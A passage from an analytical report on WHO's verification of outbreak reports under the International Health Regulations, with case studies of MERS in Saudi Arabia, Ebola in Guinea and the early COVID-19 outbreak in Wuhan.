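Some of the 35 events were never among the 40 signals, because staff record an event directly when a National Focal Point notifies WHO. The two figures therefore don't show that seven out of eight suspicions prove correct. The figure of 35 is about right, perhaps a little low. PAHO (2023), the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's office for the Americas, counted 350 events worldwide between mid-July 2022 and the end of March 2023, excluding COVID-19, or about 41 a month.

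The ten confidential notices are harder to reconcile with other counts. PAHO (2024) found only 64 new events on the Event Information Site in the year to mid-July 2024, or about five a month. The slides' figure may include updates and general announcements. WHO's report to the 2024 Health Assembly, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), records 87 event updates and 44 announcements on the site in 2023, which together come to about 11 a month.

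The screening figures also don't show how often staff are wrong to discard an item. The team of the late 1990s could recheck the few dozen events it had set aside. Nobody could recheck 59,000 items a month, but WHO could check a random sample of the signals it discards and publish the result.

WHO has fewer people to screen reports. Ramakrishnan reports that the committee overseeing the organization's emergency work raised concern about the loss of 23 per cent of WHO's emergency staff. Software can do some of the reading, but at the second stage of screening an analyst needs to know, or be able to ask, which diseases normally occur in which province.

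### A cholera outbreak in "country X"

*Global public health intelligence* includes an invented example of how WHO screens a report. An analyst at WHO's headquarters finds a news article in EIOS about unexpected deaths and a rise in patients with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in the north of "country X". The analyst suspects cholera and compares the article with other sources and past data. Cholera is rare in that part of the country, and the share of patients dying is rather high even for cholera. WHO's cholera specialists agree that the report deserves an inquiry.

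The analyst passes the report through the regional office to WHO's country office. The next day, after talking to the health ministry, the country office confirms the report. The National Focal Point also sends a notification, with new information that the outbreak is spreading.

Headquarters then spends two or three days on a rapid risk assessment with the regional and country offices. The team asks how much the disease could harm people's health, how likely it is to spread, and whether the country might fail to control it. For each question, the team considers how likely the bad outcome is and how severe it would be, and it rates the overall risk for the country, the region and the world. The outbreak meets at least two of the Annex 2 criteria, so WHO decides to tell other states through the Event Information Site. When cases and deaths keep rising, it prepares a public notice for Disease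 Outbreak News.

So other governments could hear of the outbreak about four days after the analyst read the article. In a real case, they can hear sooner if the state itself reports the outbreak. Chinese laboratories first confirmed the H7N9 bird flu virus on 31 March 2013. China notified WHO on 1 April, and WHO posted the news on the Event Information Site the same day. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) gives a median of 1.62 days between China's reports on that virus and WHO's postings.

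In the cholera example, WHO never sends a verification request, so the 24-hour time limit never starts. The country office's inquiry resolves the question, and the state then sends a notification.

The example is also an easy case, because the ministry knows about the outbreak and admits it. Had the ministry denied it, the analyst would have had only a newspaper article and some suspicious percentages. *Global public health intelligence* says that WHO can use its local staff and networks to "verify signals" while it waits for a state's answer. This is verification in the everyday sense, not the legal one. It gives WHO some evidence, but how much depends on whom the local staff know and whether those people dare to talk.

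### Why the country office asks first

Staff in a WHO country office work with the health ministry all the time. They can telephone the official who runs the cholera programme, who may know the answer at once, whereas a message to the Focal Point may have to pass through several departments. A telephone call is also a proportionate response to a vague report about a few sick people.

A verification request can also offend a state, because it comes close to accusing the state of neglecting its duty to notify. A ministry that was already preparing a notification could well resent it. WHO's staff seem aware of this risk, since *Global public health intelligence* lists "diplomatic" among the skills triage analysts need.

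Formal verification requests were very rare in WHO's Western Pacific region. Li and Li, who worked in the regional office, reviewed 34,438 emails from its IHR mailbox, dated September 2006 to January 2017. They found 89 notifications of possible international emergencies but only 13 verification requests. They consider 13 an undercount because country offices often made the inquiry instead. The regional office also did not archive its outgoing mail systematically, so some formal requests may be missing.

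Governments also used this channel to question one another. Li and Li counted 36 occasions on which one Focal Point asked another for information, usually to check a media report or follow up a notice on the Event Information Site. That is nearly three times the number of questions WHO formally put to governments in the region. Officials may find it easier to take questions from a neighbour with a sick traveller than from WHO, because WHO can alert the rest of the world.

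Almiron's slides show 370 verification requests in the Americas between June 2007 and May 2017, almost the same decade as the Western Pacific count. The two totals differ by a factor of nearly thirty. The number of States Parties, 35 in the Americas and 27 in the Western Pacific, cannot explain that difference, and outbreaks probably cannot either. The two offices must have had different habits or kept different records, so a low number of formal requests is poor evidence that WHO asked few questions.

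Africa is even harder to judge because country offices there act as intermediaries between the Focal Points and the regional office, and staff do not enter every verification request into WHO's event database. They are also less likely to record reports that turn out to be wrong, which helps to explain why 84 per cent of recorded African events from 2001 to 2020 were substantiated, compared with 57 per cent in the Americas. African governments are listed as the first source for only 19 per cent of substantiated events in 2020, compared with 74 per cent in the Americas and 82 per cent in Europe. Some of that gap may exist because ministries gave news to the country office and staff then recorded it as coming from WHO.

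WHO's formal requests to states are no longer unusual. It told the World Health Assembly in 2024 that it "routinely" asks states to verify events it has detected through informal sources. In 2025 it assessed 472 events worldwide and sent 255 verification requests, about five a week.

The drawback of asking informally first is that no deadline applies. A ministry can put off the country office for a week without breaking any rule about verification or being counted as late in any published figure. The staff who ask also have to keep working with that ministry on vaccines and clinics, which gives them a reason to be patient. This does little harm if the government is cooperative, but if the government is hiding something, the delay can use up the days when a warning would have been most useful.

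### How many replies come on time

WHO publishes its figures on replies for different regions, periods and time limits, so only some of them can go side by side.

| Region and period | Verification requests | Replies within 24 hours | Replies within 48 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific, September 2006 – January 2017 | 13 | 8 (62%) | Not given | Li and Li |
| Americas, June 2007 – May 2012 | 243 | Not given | 101 (42%) | Almiron |
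| Americas, June 2012 – May 2017 | 127 | Not given | 49 (39%) | Almiron |
| Americas, June 2017 – May 2022 | 168 | Not given | 81 (48%) | Almiron |
| Americas, 2020 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 34 (81%) | WHO |
| Europe, 2020 | 17 | 15 (88%) | 15 (88%) | WHO |
| World, 2025 | 255 | About 156 (61%) | Not given | Ramakrishnan |

The Western Pacific figure is unreliable because it is based on so few requests that one reply more or less would change it by almost eight percentage points. The long series from the Americas is more informative. Over 15 years, states there answered only 231 of 538 requests (43 per cent) within 48 hours, which is twice the legal limit.

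The Americas had their best year on record in 2020, though four of the 42 requests never received a reply. Many of the requests concerned COVID-19, and WHO thinks the urgency of the pandemic probably made replies faster and more frequent. The improvement does not seem to have spread to other years. If the two sets of figures count requests in the same way, states answered 47 of 126 requests (37 per cent) within 48 hours during the rest of the period from June 2017 to May 2022, slightly worse than in the previous ten years.

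For 2022, Almiron and Hamblion both report that 66 per cent of replies worldwide arrived "in 24-48hrs", without giving the number of requests. Read literally, this means that at most a third of replies met the 24-hour legal deadline. It could also mean that two-thirds arrived within two days. The second reading fits better with 2025, when 61 per cent of requests were answered within 24 hours, because otherwise the share answered on time would have almost doubled in three years. For 2023, WHO told the Assembly only that delays in notification and verification continued.

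States did not answer about 100 of the 2025 requests within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan points out that WHO's report leaves out whether those states replied later and why they were late. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for this information in a statement to the Assembly in May 2026. As far as the published accounts show, member states did not press for it. PHM (2026), a daily briefing by People's Health Movement campaigners, records speeches about funding and national capacity, after which the delegates noted WHO's report by consensus.

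It would help to know why states reply late, because an office that is unstaffed at weekends needs a different remedy from a minister who has ordered silence. Some of the delay is certainly practical. When WHO tested its connections in the Americas in late 2022, it could reach only 29 of the 35 Focal Points by both telephone and email. WHO also runs a yearly exercise in the Western Pacific with a made-up outbreak. Only five Focal Points sent a notification in the time allowed in 2011, and 21 did in 2015. A government loses nothing by reporting a made-up outbreak, so fear of losing tourists can hardly explain the failures.

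### What counts as an answer

Getting every state to reply on time would save only a little time. In the Americas, the median delay between the start of an event and the first information to reach WHO was between 17 and 26 days in each of the three five-year periods from 2007, much the same as in the late 1990s. A state that replies on the first day instead of the second takes one day off a delay of about three weeks, most of which passes before WHO knows enough to ask for verification.

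The published statistics also count "responses" without separating acknowledgements from real information. Maravia's acknowledgement at hour 9 may have been enough to count as a prompt response, whether or not any figures followed.

The statistics also don't measure whether a reply is true. China's reply about influenza in December 2002 reassured WHO while SARS was spreading, yet today it would count as a success, or nearly one.

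WHO records how its inquiries end. Of the 7,321 events in its database from 2001 to 2020, it substantiated 5,013 (68 per cent) and closed another 1,627 because the number of cases was normal or it expected no international risk. It classed 341, about 5 per cent or 17 a year, as "unverifiable", which means that the national authorities supplied nothing to confirm the event despite WHO's best efforts. Some of these date from before states had any duty to answer. WHO classed no event from 2020 as unverifiable, even though four requests in the Americas had gone unanswered. It must have resolved those events using other sources, or still had them among the 12 it listed as under verification.

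In the 341 cases, WHO could see that a government had not replied, but it could not see a false denial in the same way. If WHO's staff believed a ministry that blamed malaria, as Maravia's might have done, they would record the event as "no outbreak", along with more than a thousand others in which nothing unusual had happened. They would have reason to reopen it only if somebody who had seen the patients contradicted the ministry.

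## People who contradicted their governments: Saudi Arabia 2012 and Guinea 2014

The IHR let WHO consider reports from a doctor or charity that contradicts a health ministry, but they don't give anyone a right to speak to WHO. Whether a hospital doctor can safely contact WHO depends on local law, the hospital and the police. In Saudi Arabia in 2012, a microbiologist announced a new virus and lost his job within days. In Guinea in 2014, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) warned that an Ebola outbreak was spreading unusually widely, and WHO publicly disagreed.

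### A sample from Jeddah

On 13 June 2012 a man with severe breathing trouble entered the private Dr Soliman Fakeeh Hospital in Jeddah. He died 11 days later. Ali Mohamed Zaki, the Egyptian microbiologist who had set up the hospital's virology laboratory, tested the man's sputum for common respiratory viruses and found none. Saudi law required Zaki to send the sample to the Ministry of Health, and a test for H1N1 influenza was negative.

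*The story of the first MERS patient* (Hussein, 2014) gives Zaki's account of what he did next. The sputum kept damaging cells as a virus does, so he went on testing after everyone else had lost interest. A general test for coronaviruses, the family that includes SARS, was positive, but a test for SARS was negative. He doubted that anyone would believe such a result from a small private laboratory, and asked Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam for a second opinion. The group confirmed that the virus was new. It causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS).

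Zaki sent an alert to ProMED on 15 September, and ProMED published it on 20 September. Millions of pilgrims would soon travel to Mecca, and according to Davies (2017), in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response*, Zaki did not trust the Saudi government to warn other countries quickly. He also had a personal interest in publishing, because the post proved that the discovery was his.

The alert had an effect almost at once. *Coronavirus respiratory illness in Saudi Arabia* records that the Saudi ministry announced three coronavirus cases on 22 September. Doctors at St Thomas' Hospital in London had a patient from Qatar with similar symptoms. Garrett recounts in *Why a Saudi Virus Is Spreading Alarm* that they saw the alert and found that his virus matched the one from Jeddah.

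On 25 September Zaki flew to Cairo, leaving his belongings behind. Accounts differ on who ended his employment. Zaki says the hospital asked him for a letter of resignation, closed his laboratory and destroyed what was left of the sample. Garrett writes that the hospital fired him under government pressure, while Davies writes that the government dismissed him and revoked his visa. Two other Egyptian doctors, who had examined the patient, declined to co-author the paper on the virus because they feared for their jobs.

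### The ministry's complaint and Margaret Chan's answer

The Saudi ministry considered itself wronged. Ziad Memish, the deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly in May 2013 that the sample had left the country without official permission and that the ministry did not learn of the discovery for three months. The ministry accepts that Zaki sent it a sample in June, but says he did not mention a dangerous new virus.

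Zaki's own account partly supports this complaint. He had evidence of an unknown coronavirus before the Dutch laboratory confirmed it, and he does not mention telling the ministry at that stage. But the ministry had received the same sputum in June and could have investigated further.

Memish also said a Dutch patent had slowed the development of tests. Fouchier replied that his laboratory restricted only commercial use of the virus and its transfer to third parties. A WHO spokesman said the Dutch group appeared to have shared its sequencing openly, according to AFP's *Saudi to send animal samples to US in coronavirus probe* (2013). But Garrett reports that Canada's national laboratory obtained the virus only after long legal negotiations.

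Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, sided with Memish. "Tell your scientists in your country, because you're the boss," she urged the delegates, according to Heilprin's *WHO* (2013), an Associated Press report. She asked why scientists would send specimens directly to foreign laboratories and let others claim intellectual property rights on a new disease.

Garrett thinks Chan feared that Saudi Arabia would claim ownership of the MERS virus, as Indonesia had done with bird flu a few years earlier. Indonesia had withheld samples on the grounds that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford.

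Chan was talking about specimens, whereas Article 9 covers information, so she did not say that doctors should stop reporting to WHO. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because Zaki could not have made a credible report without sending a specimen to the Dutch laboratory. A doctor in a similar position would have heard the head of WHO tell governments that they were in charge of their scientists, eight months after Zaki lost his post. Davies knows of no other public statement in which Chan took a position on unofficial reports about MERS.

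### WHO's requests for data

WHO did press Saudi Arabia for information, though politely. UN News' *UN health chief urges global cooperation to tackle novel coronavirus threat* reports that at the same Assembly Chan said WHO needed more information "quickly, urgently", and announced a joint mission with the Saudi authorities. She praised China by name for its prompt reports on H7N9 bird flu but did not mention Saudi Arabia in that speech.

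A year later, Keiji Fukuda, WHO's head of health security, still spoke of "critical gaps in information". Nobody had completed a case-control study, which compares infected people with similar uninfected people to find out how the disease spreads. TradeArabia's *Saudi takes heat for spread of MERS virus* (2014), a Reuters report, describes several foreign scientists accusing the Saudis of rejecting offers of help. In the same report, Memish calls his ministry's work "nothing but collaborative".

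By early 2014, Saudi health workers were alleging on Twitter and Facebook that the ministry had concealed the extent of the outbreak. Davies reports that in May the cabinet ordered the Saudi media to quote only official sources on the disease, and that the ministry warned health workers that they could go to prison for disclosing its information.

The government was also replacing the people in charge. King Abdullah had dismissed the health minister in April after a surge in cases, and the new acting minister dismissed Memish on 2 June. The next day the ministry announced 113 cases that it had never reported, which raised the total from 575 to 688. Tariq Madani, a ministry adviser, explained them to Reuters, whose report appeared in the Lincoln Daily News:

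- Government hospitals and laboratories had confirmed 58 cases but not told the ministry.
- One specialist hospital in Jeddah had found 22 and neither told the ministry nor sent duplicate samples to government laboratories.
- Private laboratories had found the virus in 33 patients, but government laboratories had not.

In those 33 cases, the ministry had followed its policy of accepting only the government result. Madani pointed out that patients shed the virus intermittently, so the same patient can test negative once and positive another time. A doctor at a private hospital could therefore have a positive result for a patient who officially did not have MERS. The new minister changed the policy.

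Madani denied that anyone had withheld cases deliberately. The dates of the cases partly support him. CIDRAP News' *WHO fills in blanks on 113 MERS cases in Saudi Arabia* (2014) reports that 84 of the 113 occurred after 1 March 2014, during or shortly before the surge, when hospitals were probably struggling to keep up. That strain does not explain the other 29, the earliest of which dated from May 2013.

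### MSF's warnings about Ebola

In Guinea, the health ministry reported the outbreak itself. According to MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015), the charity's Geneva office learned on 14 March 2014 of a ministry report about a "mysterious disease" that had killed several health workers. European laboratories confirmed Ebola a week later, and the ministry declared the outbreak the next day. The argument that followed was about how serious the outbreak was.

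On 31 March, the charity MSF called the epidemic unprecedented in a press release, *Guinea* (2014), because it had appeared in so many places. Conakry, the capital, already had eight confirmed cases, although it was 650 kilometres from the town where MSF had started work. WHO's chief spokesman, Gregory Hartl, objected the next day. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted him as saying that the outbreak was geographically limited and its epidemiology was the same as before. But a WHO expert who was in Guinea at the time writes in Global Geneva's *Ebola Crisis* that the outbreak was obviously unlike earlier ones as soon as Conakry confirmed a case.

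Hartl's view was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. WHO had traced the Conakry and Liberian cases back to the same region, and by mid-May even MSF thought the outbreak in Liberia was under control and moved its team out. But WHO had little to gain by publicly disputing the warning only ten days after Ebola was confirmed.

In the second half of March, MSF found patients in Guinea who had reportedly come from Sierra Leone, and it also privately warned Sierra Leone's health ministry and WHO's office in Freetown. The ministry's foreign partners, the American company Metabiota and Tulane University, investigated and found no Ebola. An MSF coordinator later said there was "little room to question the formal information" from Freetown.

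Sierra Leone confirmed its first case on 26 May. When MSF opened a treatment centre in the district of Kailahun, its staff found cases everywhere, and the outbreak spread back into Guinea and Liberia. A charity's report had reached WHO, and the state had looked into it and given a wrong answer, much as China had given an incomplete answer about influenza in 2002. As in China's case, there is no clear sign that anybody lied about the test results.

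On 21 June MSF said publicly that the epidemic was out of control. Its teams soon counted more than 60 places where the virus was spreading. According to MSF, officials in Guinea and Sierra Leone and members of WHO there still insisted that the epidemic was under control, and accused the charity of causing needless panic.

### Confirmed cases only

Health workers count an Ebola case as "confirmed" once a laboratory has found the virus. They classify other patients as "probable" or "suspected", according to how strong the remaining evidence is. Infection Control Today (2014) gives the Guinean ministry's count as of 26 April:

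| Classification | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 121 | 74 |
| Probable | 41 | 34 |
| Suspected | 62 | 35 |
| Total | 224 | 143 |

Three days later the ministry told the press about 121 cases and 74 deaths (Medical Xpress, *Ebola toll rises to 74 in Guinea*, 2014). It had left out 46 per cent of the cases and 48 per cent of the deaths.

Davies writes that Guinea agreed to publish only confirmed cases and that no alerts including suspected cases were issued. She cites an MSF epidemiologist who complained that WHO's representatives were in the room and did not remind the government of its duty to warn people. But on 22 April, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) reported 208 cases, 112 of them confirmed, and attributed the figures to the Guinean ministry. Foreign governments could read the larger number on WHO's website, while Guineans who relied on the ministry's announcements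 heard about roughly half the cases.

The restriction went further in Sierra Leone, where, according to MSF, the government instructed WHO in June to report only laboratory-confirmed deaths.

Using confirmed figures is defensible because Ebola is easy to mistake for malaria or cholera. But contact tracers cannot wait for laboratory results, and Davies says they worked for months with only a fraction of the information they needed.

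The Guinean government was also concerned about its economy. Aboubacar Sidiki Diakité, who led the national emergency committee, complained that MSF's statements had unsettled investors, including mining companies and airlines. Poncin (2016), in *Marc Poncin responds to Dr Diakité's article*, quotes the complaint and answers that the authorities had played down the epidemic for political reasons, with WHO's implicit approval. Poncin was MSF's emergency coordinator in Guinea, so he is not a neutral source. Liberia was open about its cases that summer, but MSF says that few outsiders responded to its urgent requests for help.

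Fear of unrest was justified. On 4 April a crowd attacked an MSF centre in the town of Macenta, and the charity had to suspend treatment there. But Bah (2014), in *Ebola-hit Guinea calls for calm after attack on aid group*, reports that people in the town were spreading rumours that outsiders had brought the virus or that Ebola did not exist. Lower official figures were unlikely to persuade people who already doubted that the disease was real.

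### What the reviews found

WHO declared the epidemic a PHEIC in August, more than four months after MSF's first public warning. By March 2015, WHO had acknowledged that its response was slow and insufficient (Medical Xpress, 2015), and Chan had appointed an independent panel to review the response.

According to Davies, the panel found that WHO's response was ineffective because it had not listened to early warnings from non-government sources, particularly MSF. The panel also criticised WHO and the affected countries for communicating poorly with the public. In 2016, a UN panel said that some governments had played down their outbreaks by calling international charities alarmist.

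Davies notes that the 2015 panel said little about Article 9. That is understandable, because WHO had the legal power it needed. It also had MSF's warnings, its own staff in the country and the ministry's full case counts, and nothing in the IHR required it to contradict MSF.

### Davies's argument

Davies argues that Article 9 is weak because it gives WHO a right to receive reports without giving anyone a right to send them. She uses the two outbreaks to identify three difficulties.

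Acting on a report can expose the person who sent it, as it might have exposed the nurse in Maravia. In Jeddah, a single hospital laboratory had investigated the virus, so WHO would have concealed very little by withholding Zaki's name. (An employee of a small AI company might be just as easy to identify.)

WHO also cannot protect informants after it has exposed them. It has no authority over a hospital that dismisses a doctor, a ministry that cancels a visa or a court that imposes a prison sentence. The confidentiality clause in Article 9 restricts only what WHO reveals. MSF could withstand an insult from a president, but Davies reports that local organisations in Guinea that challenged the official version received sterner warnings than MSF did.

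She is still concerned that Article 9 may make some governments more secretive. Baker and Fidler expected rival sources to make governments more open, but a government can also threaten those sources, which makes news of an outbreak less likely to become public.

The evidence for this last point is weak. Saudi Arabia threatened health workers in May 2014, but it disclosed the missing cases a few weeks later. It also restricted the press and social media on many other subjects, and nothing suggests that its officials were thinking of Article 9. The evidence for the other two difficulties is stronger, but neither explains what WHO did in Guinea. MSF had already spoken publicly under its own name, so WHO would not have exposed anyone by agreeing with it.

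Davies wants WHO to publish guidelines on how it uses unofficial reports and when it keeps a source secret. She suggests that WHO work with the UN's human rights office to clarify what governments owe to people who report outbreaks, and that Emergency Committees regularly remind governments of these duties. She would also like ProMED and similar services to speak up for informants, since these services benefit from the risks informants take. She does not propose that WHO monitor human rights itself, which would exceed its mandate.

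The legal basis for this is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 3 of the IHR, which requires states to apply the rules with full respect for human rights. The Covenant protects freedom of expression, but states may limit this freedom to protect public health and suspend it in a declared emergency. Saudi Arabia had not joined the Covenant. Guidelines could therefore improve WHO's conduct fairly quickly, but they would help a doctor in Jeddah much less.

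### Whether WHO can afford to offend a government

The main reply to Davies is that WHO can do little for patients without the government's cooperation. If WHO publicly backed a dissenting doctor, it might lose access to the hospitals, the laboratory results and the officials who could stop the outbreak. Davies concedes that this problem has no easy answer, and cites a newspaper report that some WHO staff did not want to challenge Guinea over its figures in case the government stopped communicating openly.

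Chan took a similar view of her job. KFF's *Margaret Chan Gives Final Keynote Address As WHO Director General* summarises a 2017 Associated Press investigation, in which she said stern private diplomacy achieved more than public criticism. Confidential notes of her trips showed she was sometimes inclined to appease heads of state in private too.

MSF's experience in Guinea partly tests this reply, because MSF did contradict the government. In May 2014 President Alpha Condé accused MSF of exaggerating the epidemic to raise money. Poncin recalls in *Engaging with National Authorities* that the prime minister and other ministers quickly distanced themselves from the remark, and that the health minister visited MSF's treatment centre in Conakry to show support. The quarrel had no significant effect on MSF's medical work, but MSF may have lost some influence, since the committee running the response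 did not invite it to strategy meetings. Relations improved in August after Condé met MSF's international president, and the government then set up a new coordination unit at MSF's suggestion.

WHO could not count on the tolerance that Guinea's government showed MSF. MSF's centres there eventually admitted 1,939 confirmed patients, about half the number of cases the country recorded, and the government had nobody to replace MSF. WHO mainly offered advice, which a government can more easily do without.

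WHO tried the cooperative approach in Saudi Arabia for two years. It got missions into the country, but not the case-control study it kept asking for. Heymann told Reuters that public criticism of China, combined with daily scientific collaboration, had helped end the SARS epidemic within months, but he had led WHO's work on infectious diseases at the time and was defending his own record.

Even if WHO needs a government's goodwill, that justifies only staying silent. Hartl could have avoided criticising a government by declining to comment on MSF's warning, and Chan could have done so by discussing patents without telling ministers that they were their scientists' bosses.

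### Protection since 2017

The 2024 amendments did not add the protection for sources that Davies had hoped for. WHO may have internal instructions on handling informants, but the IHR do not require it to have any, so a doctor deciding whether to write to WHO cannot rely on them.

Much of the practical protection for people who report outbreaks comes from being far from the government concerned. On 23 September 2012, three days after Zaki's alert, ProMED published a post from a London hospital about the patient from Qatar. Doctors there could report the same virus without fear of the Saudi ministry, but they had a case to report only because the patient had already flown to Britain.

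## Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020, and the rule changes that followed

WHO first learned of the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic from a city government's website, so nobody had to take the risk Zaki took in Jeddah. It asked China about the outbreak the next day, and by 5 January 2020 it had alerted every other government. But a Chinese government expert did not say publicly until 20 January that the disease spread from person to person, the fact other governments most needed to know. States later argued for more than two years over rule changes meant to get such facts reported sooner.

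### Five days from a website to a warning

On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown origin, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). That report is by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's Director-General set up because the Health Assembly wanted an outside review. On 31 December the commission put a statement on its website. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, which summarises a Chinese government white paper, reports 27 patients at that point and adds that the commission told people to wear masks and avoid closed, crowded places.

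WHO's office in China found the statement the same day, translated it and sent it to the regional office. EIOS, WHO's software for scanning open sources, picked up a ProMED post about the same cluster. WHO (2020) set out these steps in a timeline published in June. An earlier version, from April, described the Wuhan commission as "reporting" the cluster, which readers could easily take to mean that China had notified WHO. WHO's staff had actually come across a notice meant for the people of Wuhan. Legally, it was an unofficial report, even though a branch of the Chinese state had written it.

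The table sets WHO's timeline beside events in China. Most of the middle column comes from an Associated Press investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) and in other outlets.

| Date | In China | At WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A commercial laboratory pieces together most of the genome of a virus resembling SARS, and alerts Wuhan officials | |
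| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission publishes its statement | Staff find the statement and the ProMED post |
| 1 January | | WHO asks China for information |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology decodes the genome | WHO's representative repeats the request and offers help |
| 3 January | Officials tell WHO about 44 cases and no deaths | |
| 5 January | By now three government laboratories and one in Shanghai have the genome | WHO alerts all states in confidence and publishes its first Disease Outbreak News notice |
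| 9 January | | WHO reports that China has identified a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | The Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome | |
| 14 January | The top health official tells the country to prepare for a pandemic | WHO calls limited spread between people possible, then says China has found no clear evidence of it |
| 20 January | Zhong Nanshan, a government expert, says publicly that the virus spreads between people | A small WHO team arrives in Wuhan |
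| 30 January | | The Director-General declares a PHEIC |

China probably missed the 24-hour deadline in Article 10. WHO's timeline doesn't give hours, but it dates the request to 1 January and China's reply to 3 January, so more than 24 hours must have passed. An acknowledgement on 2 January would have met the duty to respond to the request, but not the duty to provide available information within 24 hours. The Associated Press puts the time allowed at 24 to 48 hours, which is longer than Article 10 allows.

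Wuhan had already announced the outbreak and the national authorities could hardly deny it, so their reply conceded little. It did give WHO a higher case count, an assurance that nobody had died, and official information for its notices to other states. Article 10 would have faced a harder test if Wuhan had kept quiet and WHO had learned of the cluster from a nurse.

The rule that WHO must consult a state before acting on an unofficial report hardly delayed WHO in this case. Article 9 requires only an attempt to get verification, and WHO had already asked China for information when it told its outbreak response network about the cluster on 2 January, a day before China replied. The network's members include public health agencies, laboratories and charities. On 4 January, WHO announced the cluster on Twitter, a day before it sent governments a detailed confidential notice.

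### Taiwan's email

Several health authorities, including Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, contacted WHO on 31 December to ask what was happening. Taiwan is not a member of WHO because China regards it as part of its own territory. Taiwan's email became the subject of a long dispute. Taiwan published the text in April 2020, when American officials were accusing WHO of having ignored a warning.

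The agency wrote in the email that news reports described at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan. It added that the authorities there did not believe the disease was SARS and had "isolated" the patients for treatment, and it asked WHO to share any relevant information. Taiwanese officials later argued that any public health professional would take the isolation as a hint that the disease could pass between people. WHO replied that the email did not mention such spread.

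Both sides describe the email accurately. But hospitals also isolate patients as a precaution when they do not know what the disease is, so the phrase was weak evidence of contagion. It also came from press reports that WHO could already read. As an unofficial report, the email added very little to the Wuhan statement. Taiwan's actions are better evidence of what its officials suspected. The Panel notes that by 1 January both Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen incoming travellers.

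### The genome

A virus's genome, the full sequence of its genetic code, lets laboratories elsewhere design a test for it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded nearly all of it by 2 January, but China's National Health Commission had issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times, commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time so that the results would be consistent.

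The first reason justifies strict control of samples, but publishing a sequence does not let a virus escape from a laboratory. The second could justify a delay of a few days, but by 5 January three government laboratories had the genome and still did not publish it. Zhang Yongzhen, whose laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the virus independently, warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious. He published the sequence on 11 January, and the government laboratories released theirs the next day. The Associated Press also blames competition between Chinese institutions for the delay, so secrecy may not fully explain it.

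WHO published its first protocol for a laboratory test on 13 January, two days after Zhang released the genome. If the Wuhan institute had published its sequence on 2 January, other countries might have had a test about a week earlier. In Thailand, scientists found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

It is doubtful whether China broke the IHR by withholding the genome. The IHR require a state that has notified WHO of an event to send "laboratory results" where possible, and Article 10 extends this to a state that WHO has asked to verify a report. A genome is a laboratory result in the ordinary sense, but the IHR do not mention genetic sequences. WHO's announcement on 11 January made the matter less clear, because it described the sequences as coming from the People's Republic of China and did not thank anyone in Shanghai.

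### Whether it spread between people

WHO needed details of individual patients to judge whether the disease was contagious. On 8 January Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, complained to colleagues that it still had no laboratory diagnosis, no breakdown of cases by age, sex or place, and no epidemic curve (a chart of new cases by date). The Associated Press (AP) obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings that include this complaint. The AP would not hand over the recordings because it wanted to protect its sources, and the officials it named declined to answer questions without them.

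Patient records could have provided an important clue that the virus was spreading between people. Most patients with a confirmed exposure had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, but a substantial minority had not. Two later studies linked only 55 and 66 per cent of the early confirmed cases to the market. Infection from an animal there could not easily explain the rest, and the Panel considers it very likely that people were infecting one another in December.

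Chinese officials' own beliefs are less clear. An employee of China's disease control centre told the Associated Press that some researchers there thought the virus did not spread easily between people, because of its unusual spike protein and because they saw no new cases in early January. A public health centre in Shanghai expected it to be contagious through the airways. On 14 January, the day after WHO announced a case in Thailand, the country's top health official called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, but officials still described the chance of sustained spread as low. Some of them were probably wrong rather than dishonest. WHO could not tell whether they were mistaken or lying, because it had their conclusion but not the data behind it.

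WHO's public statements were inconsistent. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, its technical lead, told reporters that limited spread between people was certainly possible. Hours later WHO tweeted that the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of it. WHO's regional office reported evidence of limited spread on 19 January, and Zhong Nanshan confirmed on Chinese television the next day that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO team that reached Wuhan on 20 January heard about infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses, but did not get the charts that would show who had infected whom.

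According to later data from China's disease control centre, the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that rate, it grew by roughly 40 per cent in the two days between WHO's request and China's reply, and by a factor of 16 to 25 in the 17 days between the reply and Zhong's announcement. Growth was not really that steady, so these figures are rough, but fuller answers to verification requests would clearly have helped much more than faster ones.

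Earlier evidence would have helped only governments ready to use it. The Panel found that most countries did not respond adequately even after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

### WHO's praise and China's defence

WHO praised China in public while its staff complained in private. The recordings suggest that WHO hoped to coax more information from the government, and that staff feared losing access or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Ryan wanted to press harder. In FOX 13 Seattle's *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020), a longer version of the same investigation, Ryan compares the situation to SARS and says the Democratic Republic of the Congo had shared its Ebola data far more readily.

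Two outside experts told the Associated Press that pressing China harder would have been risky. Ali Mokdad of the University of Washington thought faster action by China and WHO would have saved many lives, but he and others noted that confrontation might have left WHO with no information at all. Adam Kamradt-Scott of the University of Sydney thought China might even have expelled WHO. He also thought WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had gone too far in defending China and had damaged the organization's credibility.

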